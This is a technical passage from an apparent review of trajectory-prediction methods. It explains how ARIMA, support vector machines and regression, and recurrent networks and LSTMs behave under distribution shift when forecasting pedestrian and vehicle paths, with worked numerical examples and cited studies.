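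Differencing a track once removes the dependence on position. Differencing it again removes the dependence on speed, because the second differences of a steady track are zero whether the speed is 0.8 m/s or 4 m/s. The constant-velocity model, which is ARIMA(0,2,0), therefore forecasts a steady runner's path exactly.

Now suppose the runner stops just after the last observation. The model still places them 1.6 m further ahead at every step, so its error grows from 1.6 m at step 1 to 19.2 m at step 12, and the ADE is 10.4 m. This is an error of *regime*, meaning that the rule that generated the observed positions no longer applies. Differencing can't correct it, because the observed track is identical whether the runner stops or not. A neural network given the same eight positions couldn't distinguish the two cases either, although it could learn how often people stop. Schöller and colleagues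 report a similar case in real data, where the worst constant-velocity forecast in one scene was for a pedestrian who suddenly made a sharp turn.

The orders do affect how fast the model recovers. One step after the stop, the latest displacement is zero, and ARIMA(0,2,0) correctly forecasts that the runner will stay put. ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant estimated from the eight-position track still averages six displacements of 1.6 m with one of zero, so it forecasts 1.37 m per step and is wrong by 16.5 m at step 12. Smoothing also slows recovery, because a model that treats a sudden change as noise reacts more slowly when the change is real. Run-time tests can use the unusually large one-step error at the moment of the stop to detect that conditions have changed.

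### One track or many

ARIMA(0,2,0) has no weights to fit, but most ARIMA models do, and the data used to fit them determine how they respond to a shift. One option is to estimate a single set of weights from the tracks of many agents. Suppose engineers do this for ARIMA(1,1,0) on recordings of walkers, with x measured along each person's heading. SMU's *Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models*, a set of lecture notes, derives the forecast for this model. The displacement k steps ahead is

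m + φᵏ · (last displacement − m),

where m is the average displacement. If the walkers average 0.52 m per step and φ is 0.9, the forecast for the runner slows from 1.49 m at the first step to 0.82 m at the twelfth. It ends 13.2 m ahead, 6 m short of the true position. The model has learned that people return to walking pace, which was true of its training data. Only the inputs have shifted, and the forecast is wrong even though the runner never changes speed.

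The other option is to refit the model on each track. The same ARIMA(1,1,0) is then exactly right for the runner, because it uses the runner's own average displacement of 1.6 m. But eight positions are very few to estimate from. *Enhancing Prediction and Analysis of UK Road Traffic Accident Severity Using AI* (2023), which applies ARIMA to accident data, recommends at least 40 past values. *Forecasting* treats the weights as known because estimating them makes little difference in large samples, but a three-second track is a small sample. If φ is estimated at slightly above 1, which can easily happen when someone is speeding up, the forecast speed grows without limit.

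*Greenhouse Gas Emission Prediction on Road Network using Deep Sequence Learning* (2020) describes the need to fit a separate ARIMA model to every road link as one of the method's major shortcomings. For trajectories, however, fitting each track separately also protects the forecast against a shift in level. A compromise is to fix the differencing at d = 2 with no constant, so that no typical speed enters the model, and estimate only σ and the moving-average weights from many tracks.

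Missing samples make the shortage of data worse. Each second difference uses three consecutive positions, so losing one position from the middle of an eight-position track leaves only three of its six second differences. *Traffic Modelling and Prediction via Symbolic Regression on Road Sensor Data* (2020) lists low tolerance for missing training data as a known problem of ARIMA-type models.

A gap can also corrupt the forecast directly. Suppose the tracker loses the second-to-last position of the pedestrian above, and the software treats the remaining positions as evenly spaced. Her last displacement then appears to be 1.04 m instead of 0.51 m, and the constant-velocity model places her more than 6 m too far ahead at step 12. Using the recorded times prevents this error. For models with more terms, a Kalman filter can carry the estimate across the gap, but it cannot recover what the pedestrian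 did during it.

### Why Gaussian intervals fail at manoeuvres

The usual 95% interval, the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, assumes that the shocks are independent and normally distributed. With σ = 0.05 m, the runner's sudden stop causes an error of 32 standard deviations at step 1 and 15 at step 12. People do stop suddenly, but errors this large are practically impossible under a normal distribution.

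The interval is also too narrow for gradual manoeuvres, because their shocks are not independent. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s slows evenly to a halt over five steps, or two seconds. Her displacement falls by 0.104 m each step, about two standard deviations. A single shock of that size would be unremarkable, but all five have the same sign. At step 12 she is 5.2 m short of the constant-velocity forecast, about four standard deviations and more than twice the half-width of the interval. The variance formula underestimates this error because it assumes that shocks in opposite directions partly cancel.

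Estimating σ from the agent's own track makes the problem worse. The steady runner's second differences are all zero, so the estimated σ is zero and the interval has no width. Steadier observed motion gives a narrower interval, even if the agent is about to reach a kerb. Estimating σ from many agents avoids this, but one value then has to cover both steady walking and manoeuvres, so the intervals will tend to be too wide most of the time and still too narrow when someone brakes.

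Even without manoeuvres, the intervals are usually too narrow. According to Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook section *Forecasting*, the calculation includes the random shocks but not the uncertainty in the weights or in the choice of orders, and it assumes that past patterns will continue. With eight observations, the uncertainty in the weights can be large. Conformal prediction avoids assuming normally distributed errors by using the errors observed on calibration data, but manoeuvres must be as common in those data as in deployment.

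### What ARIMA has been used for

For ARIMA in general, Zhao and colleagues cite the textbook by Box, Jenkins, Reinsel and Ljung and a 2016 paper, "Time series forecasting using improved ARIMA". In transport, ARIMA has long been used to predict traffic conditions rather than trajectories. *Advanced Traffic Management Systems* (2018) dates the first such use to 1979 and describes ARIMA as the main method for traffic time series since then. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Route Planning for Minimizing Travel Time* (2020) uses it to forecast the number of pedestrians, not where each one will go. These uses suit ARIMA better than trajectory prediction does, because a road sensor can supply a long series from one place. Their errors are measured in vehicles or people counted, so they can't be used to estimate displacement error.

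More relevant evidence comes from Schöller and colleagues, who tested simple baselines alongside neural networks on the ETH and UCY recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. Each track had 8 observed positions and up to 12 to predict. Three of their predictors are ARIMA models or close relatives, although the paper doesn't describe them that way. One of these, a linear regression, computes each future coordinate as a weighted sum of the whole observed track, so it is a direct rather than a recursive autoregression. They trained it on four scenes and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each scene was the test scene once.

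| Predictor | Relation to ARIMA | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | ARIMA(0,2,0) | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| Linear regression | Direct autoregression, fitted across many pedestrians | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| Constant acceleration | ARIMA(0,3,0) | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |

Differencing a third time more than doubled the error, so the latest acceleration predicted motion over the next five seconds poorly. It is more surprising that the regression did worse than constant velocity on average, because constant velocity is itself a weighted sum of the last two positions and the regression could have learned to reproduce it exactly. Instead, it learned other weights from the four training scenes, and its ADE on the held-out fifth scene matched that of constant velocity in one case and was higher in the other four.

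These figures also provide a rough check of the variance formula. The ADE over twelve steps should be about 0.46 of the FDE if errors grow as the formula predicts, or 0.54 if they grow in proportion to time. For constant velocity, the measured ratio is 0.39/0.83, or 0.47. An FDE of 0.83 m implies a σ of about 0.026 m in each coordinate, roughly half the value in the example above. The check is approximate because some of the test tracks ended before the twelfth step. It also uses average errors, so the formula may describe ordinary walking well and still badly underestimate the error when someone stops.

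## Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) makes a prediction by comparing a new case with stored examples from its training data. In trajectory prediction, an SVM *classifier* labels the observed motion, for example as "lane change left" or "keep lane", and a second model then has to predict the path. *Support vector regression* (SVR) outputs numbers, so it can forecast coordinates directly.

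In *An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Altché and de La Fortelle (2018) explain that maneuver labels make a model easier to train and evaluate but give a planner only rough information. For example, "lane change left" doesn't specify where the car will be in two seconds. Despite this limitation, driving researchers have mainly used SVMs as classifiers.

### The margin and the kernel

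Suppose a classifier has to recognise lane changes from a single feature, a car's sideways speed. In the training data, three cars that stay in their lane have speeds of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, and three that change lane have speeds of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1 m/s. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 m/s separates the two groups. An SVM sets the threshold at 0.4 m/s because that leaves the largest gap to the nearest example on each side. This gap of 0.2 m/s is the *margin*. The examples at 0.2 and 0.6 m/s are the *support vectors*. They alone determine the threshold, so it would be the same if the fastest car had moved at 2 m/s instead of 1.1.

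With several features, the threshold becomes a flat boundary called a hyperplane. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) proposes finding such a boundary between lane keeping and lane changing. Real examples of the two classes overlap, so most SVMs allow some on the wrong side of the boundary. A parameter C sets the penalty for each one.

A flat boundary is often the wrong shape. A car doing 14 m/s (50 km/h) at 60 m from a red light can stop by braking at 1.6 m/s², but at 20 m it needs 4.9 m/s². The braking it needs grows with the square of its speed, so a curve separates the drivers who can stop comfortably from those who can't. A *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two cases are, lets an SVM produce curved boundaries. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

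K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

It equals 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster. The label for a new case z is the sign of the score

s(z) = α₁y₁K(x₁, z) + … + α_N y_N K(x_N, z) + b,

where each x is a training example, y is its label (+1 or −1), α is a weight and b is a constant. The weight is zero for every example that is not a support vector. Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2011) use this formula in *Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data*. They point out that training has no local optima, so the optimiser can't get stuck on a poor solution, as it can with a neural network.

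### Lane changes

An early application, *Using Support Vector Machines for Lane-Change Detection* (Mandalia and Salvucci, 2005), used data from an instrumented car. *Learning Based Approach for Online Lane Change Intention Prediction* (Kumar, 2012) explains that the inputs were the variances of signals such as speed and steering angle over short windows, because variance captures change. The best version, which used lane positions, was 97.9% accurate and made 87% of its correct detections within 0.3 s of the start of the manoeuvre.

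In *Inferring Driver Intent*, Salvucci had earlier compared each driver's behaviour with that of simulated drivers. That method was 85% accurate and detected 80% of lane changes within half a second. The SVM's 87% isn't directly comparable with that 80%, because it leaves out any lane changes the SVM missed altogether. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If 95% of the test cases are lane keeping, a classifier that never predicts a lane change is 95% accurate.

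Kumar used an SVM to predict lane changes. It gave probabilities for a left change, a right change and no change, and a Bayesian filter combined successive outputs to reduce false alarms. He collected data from different drivers on different highways to check the method's robustness. The method predicted all 69 lane changes in the test, on average 1.3 s before the car crossed the lane marking and at most 3.29 s before. The average precision was 0.72, so more than a quarter of the predicted lane changes were false alarms.

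Those 1.3 seconds begin when the lane change is already under way. If a car starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane and moves sideways at 0.6 m/s, it has already moved about a metre 1.3 s before its centre reaches the marking. Mandalia and Salvucci measure time from the start of the manoeuvre, while Kumar measures back from the crossing, so the two studies' timing figures cannot be compared.

Kumar also describes a system that used a relevance vector machine, a Bayesian relative of the SVM, to detect lane changes up to 3 s before the manoeuvre began. It detected 80% of lane changes but raised many false alarms. He attributes the early warning mainly to a camera that tracked the driver's head. A self-driving car has no such camera in the cars around it, and Woo and Ji argue that a system for predicting other drivers should leave out steering angle, eye movement and head motion because it can't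 measure them from outside. Kumar's data came from a car that tracked its position in its own lane, so his results may also be too optimistic for other vehicles. Han, Tan and Eledath (2007), in *Preceding Vehicle Trajectory Prediction by Multi-Cue Integration*, worked on the harder problem of predicting other vehicles, using an SVM to recognise lane changes by the vehicle in front from video of its motion and appearance.

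### Drivers who run red lights

Aoude and colleagues asked whether a driver approaching a red light would stop. Roadside radar at one intersection in Christiansburg, Virginia, recorded about three million approaches by drivers who didn't know about the experiment. The researchers selected 1,673 drivers who ran the light and 13,724 who stopped, but used only 400 tracks in their first tests.

The inputs were the car's distance to the intersection, speed and acceleration, each summarised by its mean and variance over the last four measurements. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel labelled the driver as compliant or violating at every time step, and a Bayesian filter combined these labels. The system made its final classification when the car was 1.6 s or 10 m from the intersection, whichever came first, to leave time for a driver to react to a warning.

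The first two columns of the table show the measured rates for three of their settings. The third shows what those rates would mean if, for illustration, one driver in 100 ran the light.

| Violators detected | Compliant drivers wrongly flagged | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 74.4% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| 84.7% | 7.1% | 8.3 |
| 89.8% | 11.2% | 12.3 |

Even the most cautious of these settings would produce almost seven false alarms for each correct one. With 400 tracks, a 5.1% false-alarm rate represents at most about 20 compliant drivers, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. When both methods flagged 11.2% of compliant drivers, a hidden Markov model, which models the sequence of measurements, detected 94.6% of violators, more than the SVM. The SVM did better at lower false-alarm rates.

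These rates are for the intersection where the system was trained. Aoude and colleagues randomly split the tracks from that intersection into training and test sets and didn't test the classifier elsewhere, although the project had recorded two other intersections. Their later paper, *Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections and Validation on Large Naturalistic Data Set* (2012), reports significant improvements over three traditional methods, but its data also came from Christiansburg.

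Moving to a new intersection could affect performance a good deal. *System and Method for Providing Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections* (2015), a patent on the same work, notes that whether drivers stop depends on their age and reaction time, and on their speed and distance from the intersection when the light turns yellow. It also lists the settings that detected the most violators while keeping false alarms below 5% in one test. With those settings, false alarms might exceed 5% at an intersection with faster traffic.

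SVMs are an older method for predicting lane changes. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) discusses them under traditional machine learning. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) sorts vehicles into the same three classes as Kumar, but with a transformer.

### How a wrong label becomes a wrong position

A classifier's output has a displacement error only after a second model turns the label into a path. Suppose a car is about to move into the next lane, 3.5 m away, and the classifier outputs "keep lane". The second model places the car in the middle of its present lane, so once the car has changed lanes, the forecast is 3.5 m off sideways, even if the predicted speed is correct. Predicting a lane change when the car stays in its lane causes an error of the same size.

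Misclassifying whether a driver will stop can cause larger errors. At 14 m/s, a car that is 1.6 s from the stop line is 22.4 m away. If the classifier labels the driver as compliant, the second model forecasts a stop at the line. If the driver instead continues at the same speed, the car is 22.4 m past the line after 3.2 s. Altché and de La Fortelle note that a path drawn from a predicted behaviour is only as robust as the classifier. A low misclassification rate can therefore barely change the average displacement error but greatly increase the error's highest percentiles, which determine safety margins.

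None of these studies covers pedestrians. The same two-stage method could be used at a kerb, with the labels "wait" and "cross", but a pedestrian can stop within a step or two and so gives less warning than a braking car.

One way to limit the damage is to keep several possible paths and weight them by probability, but an SVM score isn't a probability. A score of 2 puts a case further from the boundary than a score of 1, but it doesn't show how often such cases turn out to be lane changes. *Calibration* converts scores into probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, takes cases held out from training and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores and true labels:

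p = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)),

where A and B are the fitted constants.

The calibrated probability depends on how common each manoeuvre was in the held-out data. Suppose engineers calibrate a red-light classifier on equal numbers of compliant and violating drivers, and a certain score corresponds to an 80% chance of a violation, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one driver in 100 runs the light in real traffic, and each group otherwise behaves as before, the odds at that score fall to 4 to 99, a chance of about 4%. This matters because Altché and de La Fortelle report that many researchers use purposely recorded or hand-picked tracks that don't represent average driving.

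Filtering can also make the probabilities too extreme. In Aoude and colleagues' system, each window shares three of its four measurements with the one before. A standard Bayesian filter treats successive outputs as independent evidence, so it can produce a probability near 0 or 1 by counting the same evidence several times.

### Support vector regression

SVR fits a function f whose output is a number, such as an agent's displacement at some future step. It uses the *ε-insensitive loss*, which ignores errors smaller than ε:

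loss = max(0, |y − f(x)| − ε)

With ε = 0.05 m, an error of 0.04 m costs nothing and an error of 0.12 m costs 0.07. The loss grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square, so one badly tracked pedestrian distorts the fit less than in ordinary least-squares regression. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses),

where w is the vector of the function's weights and ‖w‖ is larger for a steeper function. SVR therefore looks for the flattest function that keeps most examples within ε. C determines how much the remaining errors count against flatness. If C is very large, the function bends to fit a few odd tracks. If it is very small, the function may ignore sudden stops because they are rare. A larger ε usually leaves fewer support vectors and gives a coarser fit.

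The forecast for a new case z is a weighted sum of kernel values plus a constant:

f(z) = β₁K(x₁, z) + … + β_N K(x_N, z) + b

Each β lies between −C and C, and it is zero for any training example whose error is less than ε.

Standard SVR has only one output, so forecasting 12 future positions directly requires 24 regressors, one for each coordinate at each step. Argoverse 2's 60 steps would require 120. Each regressor is trained separately, so the forecast for step 7 can land behind the forecast for step 6. Recursive forecasting needs only two regressors, one for each coordinate.

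SVR seems to have been used much less in trajectory prediction than SVM classifiers. Altché and de La Fortelle list SVMs among the methods for classifying behaviour, but give regression forests and neural networks as their examples of regression methods. SVR's behaviour under distribution shift therefore has to be worked out mainly from its formula.

### Outside the training range

The runner from the earlier example moves at a steady 4 m/s, or 1.6 m per step, while all the training data come from people walking at 0.8 to 1.8 m/s. Suppose an SVR model forecasts a person's displacement per step from their speed alone. It has a Gaussian kernel with γ = 2, and its fastest support vector is at 1.8 m/s. These values and the value of b below are illustrative.

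The runner is 2.2 m/s faster than the nearest support vector, so that support vector's kernel value is exp(−2 × 2.2²) = exp(−9.68), or about 0.00006. The other support vectors are slower, so their kernel values are even smaller. With 100 support vectors and no weight larger than 1, the sum is at most about 6 mm, so the forecast is almost exactly b, whatever the model learned about walkers.

The Gaussian SVR forecasts walking pace for the runner from the first step. If b is 0.52 m per step, the forecast falls short by 1.08 m at every step, a total of about 13 m after twelve. The forecast from the ARIMA(1,1,0) model fitted to walkers also slowed to walking pace, but gradually, and ended 6 m short.

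The kernel value falls quickly outside the training range:

| Person's speed | Difference from the fastest support vector | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s | 0 | 1 |
| 2.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.61 |
| 2.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.14 |
| 3.3 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.01 |
| 4.0 m/s | 2.2 m/s | 0.00006 |

With a smaller γ, the kernel value falls more slowly with distance. With γ = 0.2, it would be 0.38 for the runner. But the forecast would then depend on how the walkers' weights happened to add up at 4 m/s, where there are no training data to correct it.

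With a linear kernel, K(x, z) = x · z, the weighted sum reduces to f(z) = w · z + b, a straight line that continues beyond the data. If every walker kept a steady pace, the displacement per step would be exactly 0.4 s times the speed, and a line with that slope would also predict the runner's displacement exactly.

With a large C, linear support vector regression (SVR) fits the flattest line that stays within ε of the training examples. For walkers moving at 0.8 to 1.8 m/s and ε = 0.05 m, the line predicts 0.37 m per time step at the lowest speed and 0.67 m at the highest, so its slope is 0.30 instead of 0.40. Its error for walkers is at most 5 cm per step, but for a runner at 4 m/s it predicts 1.33 m per step instead of 1.60 m, and after 12 steps the forecast is 3.2 m short. Testing only on walkers would not reveal this problem.

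Classifiers with a Gaussian kernel have the same weakness. Far from the training data the score returns to b, so every unfamiliar case gets the same label. If that label is "compliant", a classifier like the one in Christiansburg would predict that a driver approaching the light far faster than anyone in the training data will stop.

For regression, engineers can remove much of the problem by training the SVR to predict how much the next displacement will differ from the last one observed. This difference averages about zero for walkers, so b should also be close to zero. Far from the training data, the forecast then returns to constant velocity instead of walking pace, which is correct for the steady runner. If the runner starts to brake, the model won't apply what it learned about how walkers slow down, because its kernel values are still close to zero.

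## Recurrent networks and LSTMs

A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a memory, a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, from each step to the next. It applies the same weights at every step, so it can process an observation window of any length, whereas support vector regression needs the whole window at once and therefore a fixed-length input. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second memory and three gates that control what enters that memory, what stays in it and what the rest of the network receives from it.

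### The plain recurrent update

Let x(t) be the input at step t, for example the agent's latest displacement. The network computes its new hidden state from this input and the previous hidden state:

h(t) = tanh( W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b ),

where W and U are matrices of weights and b is a list of constants. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1. A linear output layer, with weights V and constant a, converts the hidden state into a forecast:

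ŷ(t) = V h(t) + a.

A network with a single hidden value shows how the memory works. Let W = 1, U = 0.5 and b = 0, and suppose a pedestrian's last three displacements are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 m. The hidden value is 0.46 after the first displacement, 0.62 after the second and 0.30 after the third. For a pedestrian who stood still throughout, it stays at 0. Both pedestrians have a latest displacement of 0, but their hidden values differ, so the output layer can predict that the one who has just stopped is more likely to start walking again.

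During training, software compares the forecasts with the true positions and works backwards through the steps to find how each weight contributed to the error. This calculation needs the effect of an early hidden value on a late one. With one hidden value, every step multiplies that effect by

U × (1 − h(t)²).

The second factor never exceeds 1, so the product is often smaller than 1. If it is 0.8 at every step, the first position's effect shrinks to 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, by the eighth position. Across the 50 positions of an Argoverse 2 track, it shrinks to 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.00002, and the network can hardly learn to use the early positions. This is the *vanishing gradient* problem. If the product is 1.2 instead, the effect grows more than 7,000-fold over 49 steps, and the weights change erratically. Engineers can cap a gradient that is too large, but capping doesn't restore one that has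 vanished.

Vanishing gradients are a minor concern for pedestrian models with eight positions but a serious one for many driving models. Altché and de La Fortelle trained their highway network on 10-second windows of 100 positions. They used an LSTM because researchers generally consider it more robust on long series, but they left the comparison with simpler recurrent networks to future work.

### One time step of an LSTM

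An LSTM has a *cell state* c(t) as well as a hidden state. Park, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Prediction of Vehicle Trajectory via LSTM Encoder-Decoder Architecture*, give the standard equations:

forget gate: f = sigmoid( W₁x(t) + U₁h(t−1) + b₁ )

input gate: i = sigmoid( W₂x(t) + U₂h(t−1) + b₂ )

output gate: o = sigmoid( W₃x(t) + U₃h(t−1) + b₃ )

candidate: g = tanh( W₄x(t) + U₄h(t−1) + b₄ )

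cell state: c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

hidden state: h(t) = o × tanh( c(t) )

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), gives a value between 0 and 1, so a gate works like a valve between closed and open. Gates multiply each cell separately.

Suppose one cell holds 0.8 from the previous step. The new input produces a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5, a candidate of 0.6 and an output gate of 0.7. The cell keeps 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its old content and adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, for a new value of 1.02. The hidden value is 0.7 × tanh(1.02), or about 0.54. If a pedestrian suddenly stops, a trained network can set the forget gate close to 0 and erase what the cell held about her walking speed.

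The addition in the cell-state equation reduces the vanishing gradient problem. Along the direct path from one cell state to the next, each step multiplies the effect of the old value only by the forget gate, f. With f at 0.99, 61% of the effect remains after 49 steps. This works only while the forget gate stays nearly open, because at f = 0.8 the effect along that path vanishes as fast as in the plain network.

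### From an observed track to a forecast

Many recurrent predictors consist of two networks, an *encoder* and a *decoder*. In the design of Park and colleagues, the encoder processes the observed positions and passes its final cell state to the decoder, which predicts the future trajectory from that state one step at a time. Each output becomes the decoder's next input, so this is recursive forecasting. The decoder gets no other information about the past, so the forecast cannot use anything the encoder did not store in its two layers of 256 cells.

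Their decoder chooses among 756 rectangles on the road, each 5 m long and 0.875 m wide, plus one option for leaving the map. Choosing a rectangle instead of outputting coordinates turns forecasting into classification and allows a *beam search*, which keeps the ten most probable sequences of rectangles at each step instead of only one. This limits resolution, because a car can be up to 2.5 m ahead of or behind the centre of the correct rectangle.

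Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs*, use a recurrent decoder that receives the encoder's summary and its own previous state at every future step. A wrong position predicted at one step therefore doesn't become an input at the next.

For each future step, their decoder also outputs the five parameters of a probability distribution: the mean position along and across the road, the standard deviation in each direction, and the correlation between the two. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood.

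A single bell curve is a poor description when the future could go two ways. Deo and Trivedi give the example of a driver closing in on a slower car, who can either brake or change lane and accelerate. The average of those two futures is to stay in lane without braking, straight towards the car ahead. To prevent such averages, they define six manoeuvres by combining three lateral options (keep lane, change left, change right) with two longitudinal ones (normal driving and braking). A separate LSTM estimates the probability of each manoeuvre, and the decoder produces a distribution for each:

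P(future given past) = sum over the six manoeuvres m of P(m given past) × P(future given m and past).

The probabilities depend on the definitions. "Braking", for instance, means that the car's average speed over the next five seconds is less than 0.8 times its current speed, so a driver who slows from 30 to 25 m/s counts as driving normally.

A *mixture density network* outputs several weighted bell curves. Training determines what each curve represents, so manoeuvres don't have to be defined in advance. Zyner, Worrall and Nebot (2018), in *Naturalistic Driver Intention and Path Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks*, used six curves per step to forecast the paths of cars at roundabouts. They then grouped nearby curves and linked the groups into a few ranked paths, because six overlapping curves at each of 60 steps are of little use to a planner.

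### Neighbours in Social LSTM

The predictors described so far can account for other people only if someone adds them to the input. *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) uses one LSTM for each person in the scene and connects the networks through a pooling layer. At each time step, this layer collects the hidden states of the people near each person and passes them to that person's LSTM. It usually divides the area around the person into a grid and adds together the hidden states within each square. The pooled input therefore has a fixed size however many people are present, and it preserves their approximate positions.

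Sharing neighbours' hidden states gives a network more information than sharing only their positions would. Two people at the same spot can have different hidden states if one of them has just slowed down. Alahi and colleagues report that their model outperformed earlier forecasting methods by more than 42%, and that it learned to predict collision avoidance and people walking in groups.

The pooling also creates new ways for conditions to differ from training. If the training data never had more than two neighbours in one grid square, each pooled value stayed between −2 and 2 during training. Five people in that square at a festival can push a value to nearly 5. When the model forecasts everyone jointly, an error in one person's forecast can also spread to the forecasts for people nearby.

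For freeway driving, Deo and Trivedi fed the tracks of up to six surrounding vehicles directly into their model, since lanes make it easy to identify the relevant cars. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of an LSTM given only the car's own track, and the advantage seemed to grow for forecasts further into the future.

### Teacher forcing and recursive error

A recursive decoder takes the previous position as input. *Teacher forcing* means supplying the true previous position at every training step, regardless of what the network forecast. This makes training easy because it reduces the task to separate one-step forecasts. In deployment the true future positions are unknown, so the network has to use its own forecasts, including any mistakes.

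Suppose a pedestrian walks steadily at 0.52 m per step, and a network always forecasts a displacement 2 cm longer than the one it received. With teacher forcing, its error is 2 cm at every step, which looks excellent. In recursive use, it forecasts 0.54 m, receives 0.54 m and forecasts 0.56 m. The error in the displacement grows by 2 cm per step, and the error in the position is the sum of these:

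0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 1.56 m.

The runner example in earlier sections assumed that no walker in the training data moved more than 0.72 m per step. This forecast exceeds that limit at step 11, although the pedestrian is an ordinary walker whose speed never changes. By then the network's own errors have taken its input outside the training range, where its next error may be much larger than 2 cm. Recursive forecasting can therefore cause a distribution shift even when the place and the people resemble those in the training data.

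Zyner and colleagues compared ways of training on their roundabout data. One network learned only from its error one step ahead, much as in teacher forcing, and then forecast 60 steps of 0.08 s with a mean error of 7.32 m. A second network ran for all 60 steps during training, with samples from its own output as inputs, and learned from its errors along the whole path. Its mean error was 1.34 m. A constant-velocity model had a mean error of 2.30 m, far better than the one-step network. The one-step network's error on its worst 1% of tracks was 9.26 m, not much above its mean, so it was doing badly on almost all tracks.

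However, training the network on its own outputs unexpectedly taught it to ignore them. Each fed-back input was one random sample from the forecast distribution. Where the distribution included both a left turn and a right turn, successive samples could put the car on one side of the roundabout and then the other, at an impossible speed, which made the inputs useless. To check that the network was ignoring them, the researchers trained another network with zeros as its only inputs during the forecast. Its mean error was just 0.11 m higher, so the forecasts depended almost entirely on the memory left by the observed track.

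Forecasting in fewer, longer steps gives errors less chance to build up. Park and colleagues found that forecasting every 0.1 s hurt accuracy at their 2 s horizon, so they trained the decoder to forecast every 0.2 s, which halved the number of steps to ten. Their beam search keeps ten candidate sequences, which helps when an early choice between paths turns out wrong. It can't help if the network overestimates speed, because all ten sequences share that error.

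### A fixed maximum on the forecast

In an LSTM, each hidden value is an output gate between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh between −1 and 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) proves that this holds in every layer of a stacked network. The cell state has no such limit, as *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) notes, but it reaches the output only through tanh. In a plain RNN, the hidden values are outputs of tanh, so the same bound applies.

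A linear output layer forecasts the next displacement as

d̂ = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + a.

Since no hidden value can exceed 1 in size, the forecast must be smaller than

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ| + a.

Training fixes this maximum, and no input can raise it afterwards. Suppose a network trained on walkers has four hidden values with output weights 0.30, −0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and a constant of 0.25 m. Its forecast can never exceed 1.0 m per step. The fastest walker covers 0.72 m per step, so tests on walkers would not reveal the limit. The runner covers 1.6 m per step, so the forecast falls short by at least 0.6 m at every step and by at least 7.2 m after twelve steps.

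The limit can also make the network overconfident. Networks usually compute the standard deviation as the exponential of another linear output, so it too has a fixed maximum. If that maximum is 0.5 m, the runner ends up more than 14 standard deviations from the forecast.

Toller, Geiger and Hussain (2024), in *Activation Bottleneck*, prove that if any layer of a network has bounded values and the layers after it are of the ordinary kinds, the network's output is bounded. On a series that grows without limit, the network's error therefore also grows without limit, however it was trained. They also trained small networks on a straight line between −10 and 10 and tested them from −20 to 20. The standard LSTM, with ten hidden units, struggled to follow the line, while a version with linear functions in place of tanh followed it easily. They present these results only as plots, and one simulated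 line is weak evidence of how large the errors would be on real tracks.

A pedestrian can cover only a limited distance in five seconds, so in practice the size of a trained network's maximum output matters. Rescaling the data doesn't remove this maximum, because converting the output back into metres with a fixed factor only multiplies the maximum by that factor. More hidden units can raise it, and real predictors have far more than four. Deo and Trivedi used 128, and Altché and de La Fortelle used 256.

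The best measurements of such a limit come from river forecasting. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained five LSTMs with 64 hidden units each on rainfall and river flow in Switzerland. The trained weights capped their average forecast at 73 mm of flow per day, whatever the input. The training data included 66 daily values above 73 mm, among them a flood of 183 mm. These values made up about 0.01% of the training data, so fitting them badly hardly affected the average error. This suggests that a few runners in the training data wouldn't guarantee that a pedestrian predictor could output running speeds.

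The networks' highest forecast was 60 mm, below the 73 mm limit, and it stayed there when the researchers supplied 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. The forecasts stopped rising even though many of the hidden values weren't close to 1. For most one-day storms, the input gate had closed and kept the extreme rainfall out of the cell state, or the forget gate had discarded most of the past. An extreme input can thus change the gates as well. Raising the number of hidden units to 256 and adding American rivers increased the limit to 194 mm, but the highest forecast was only 110 mm. These numbers don't apply to pedestrians, but the gates and the tanh are the same, so the runner's shortfall is at least 0.6 m per step.

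### Designs that avoid the limit

As with support vector regression, one solution is to let the network forecast only a correction r(k) to constant velocity:

p̂(t+k) = p(t) + k · [p(t) − p(t−1)] + r(k).

For the steady runner, the right correction is zero. Any network can output zero, but one trained on walkers might not. If r(k) can't exceed 0.3 m per step, the error for the steady runner is at most 3.6 m after twelve steps. But if the runner stops, the correction should be −1.6 m per step, and the same limit means the network will forecast that the runner continues at 1.3 m per step or more.

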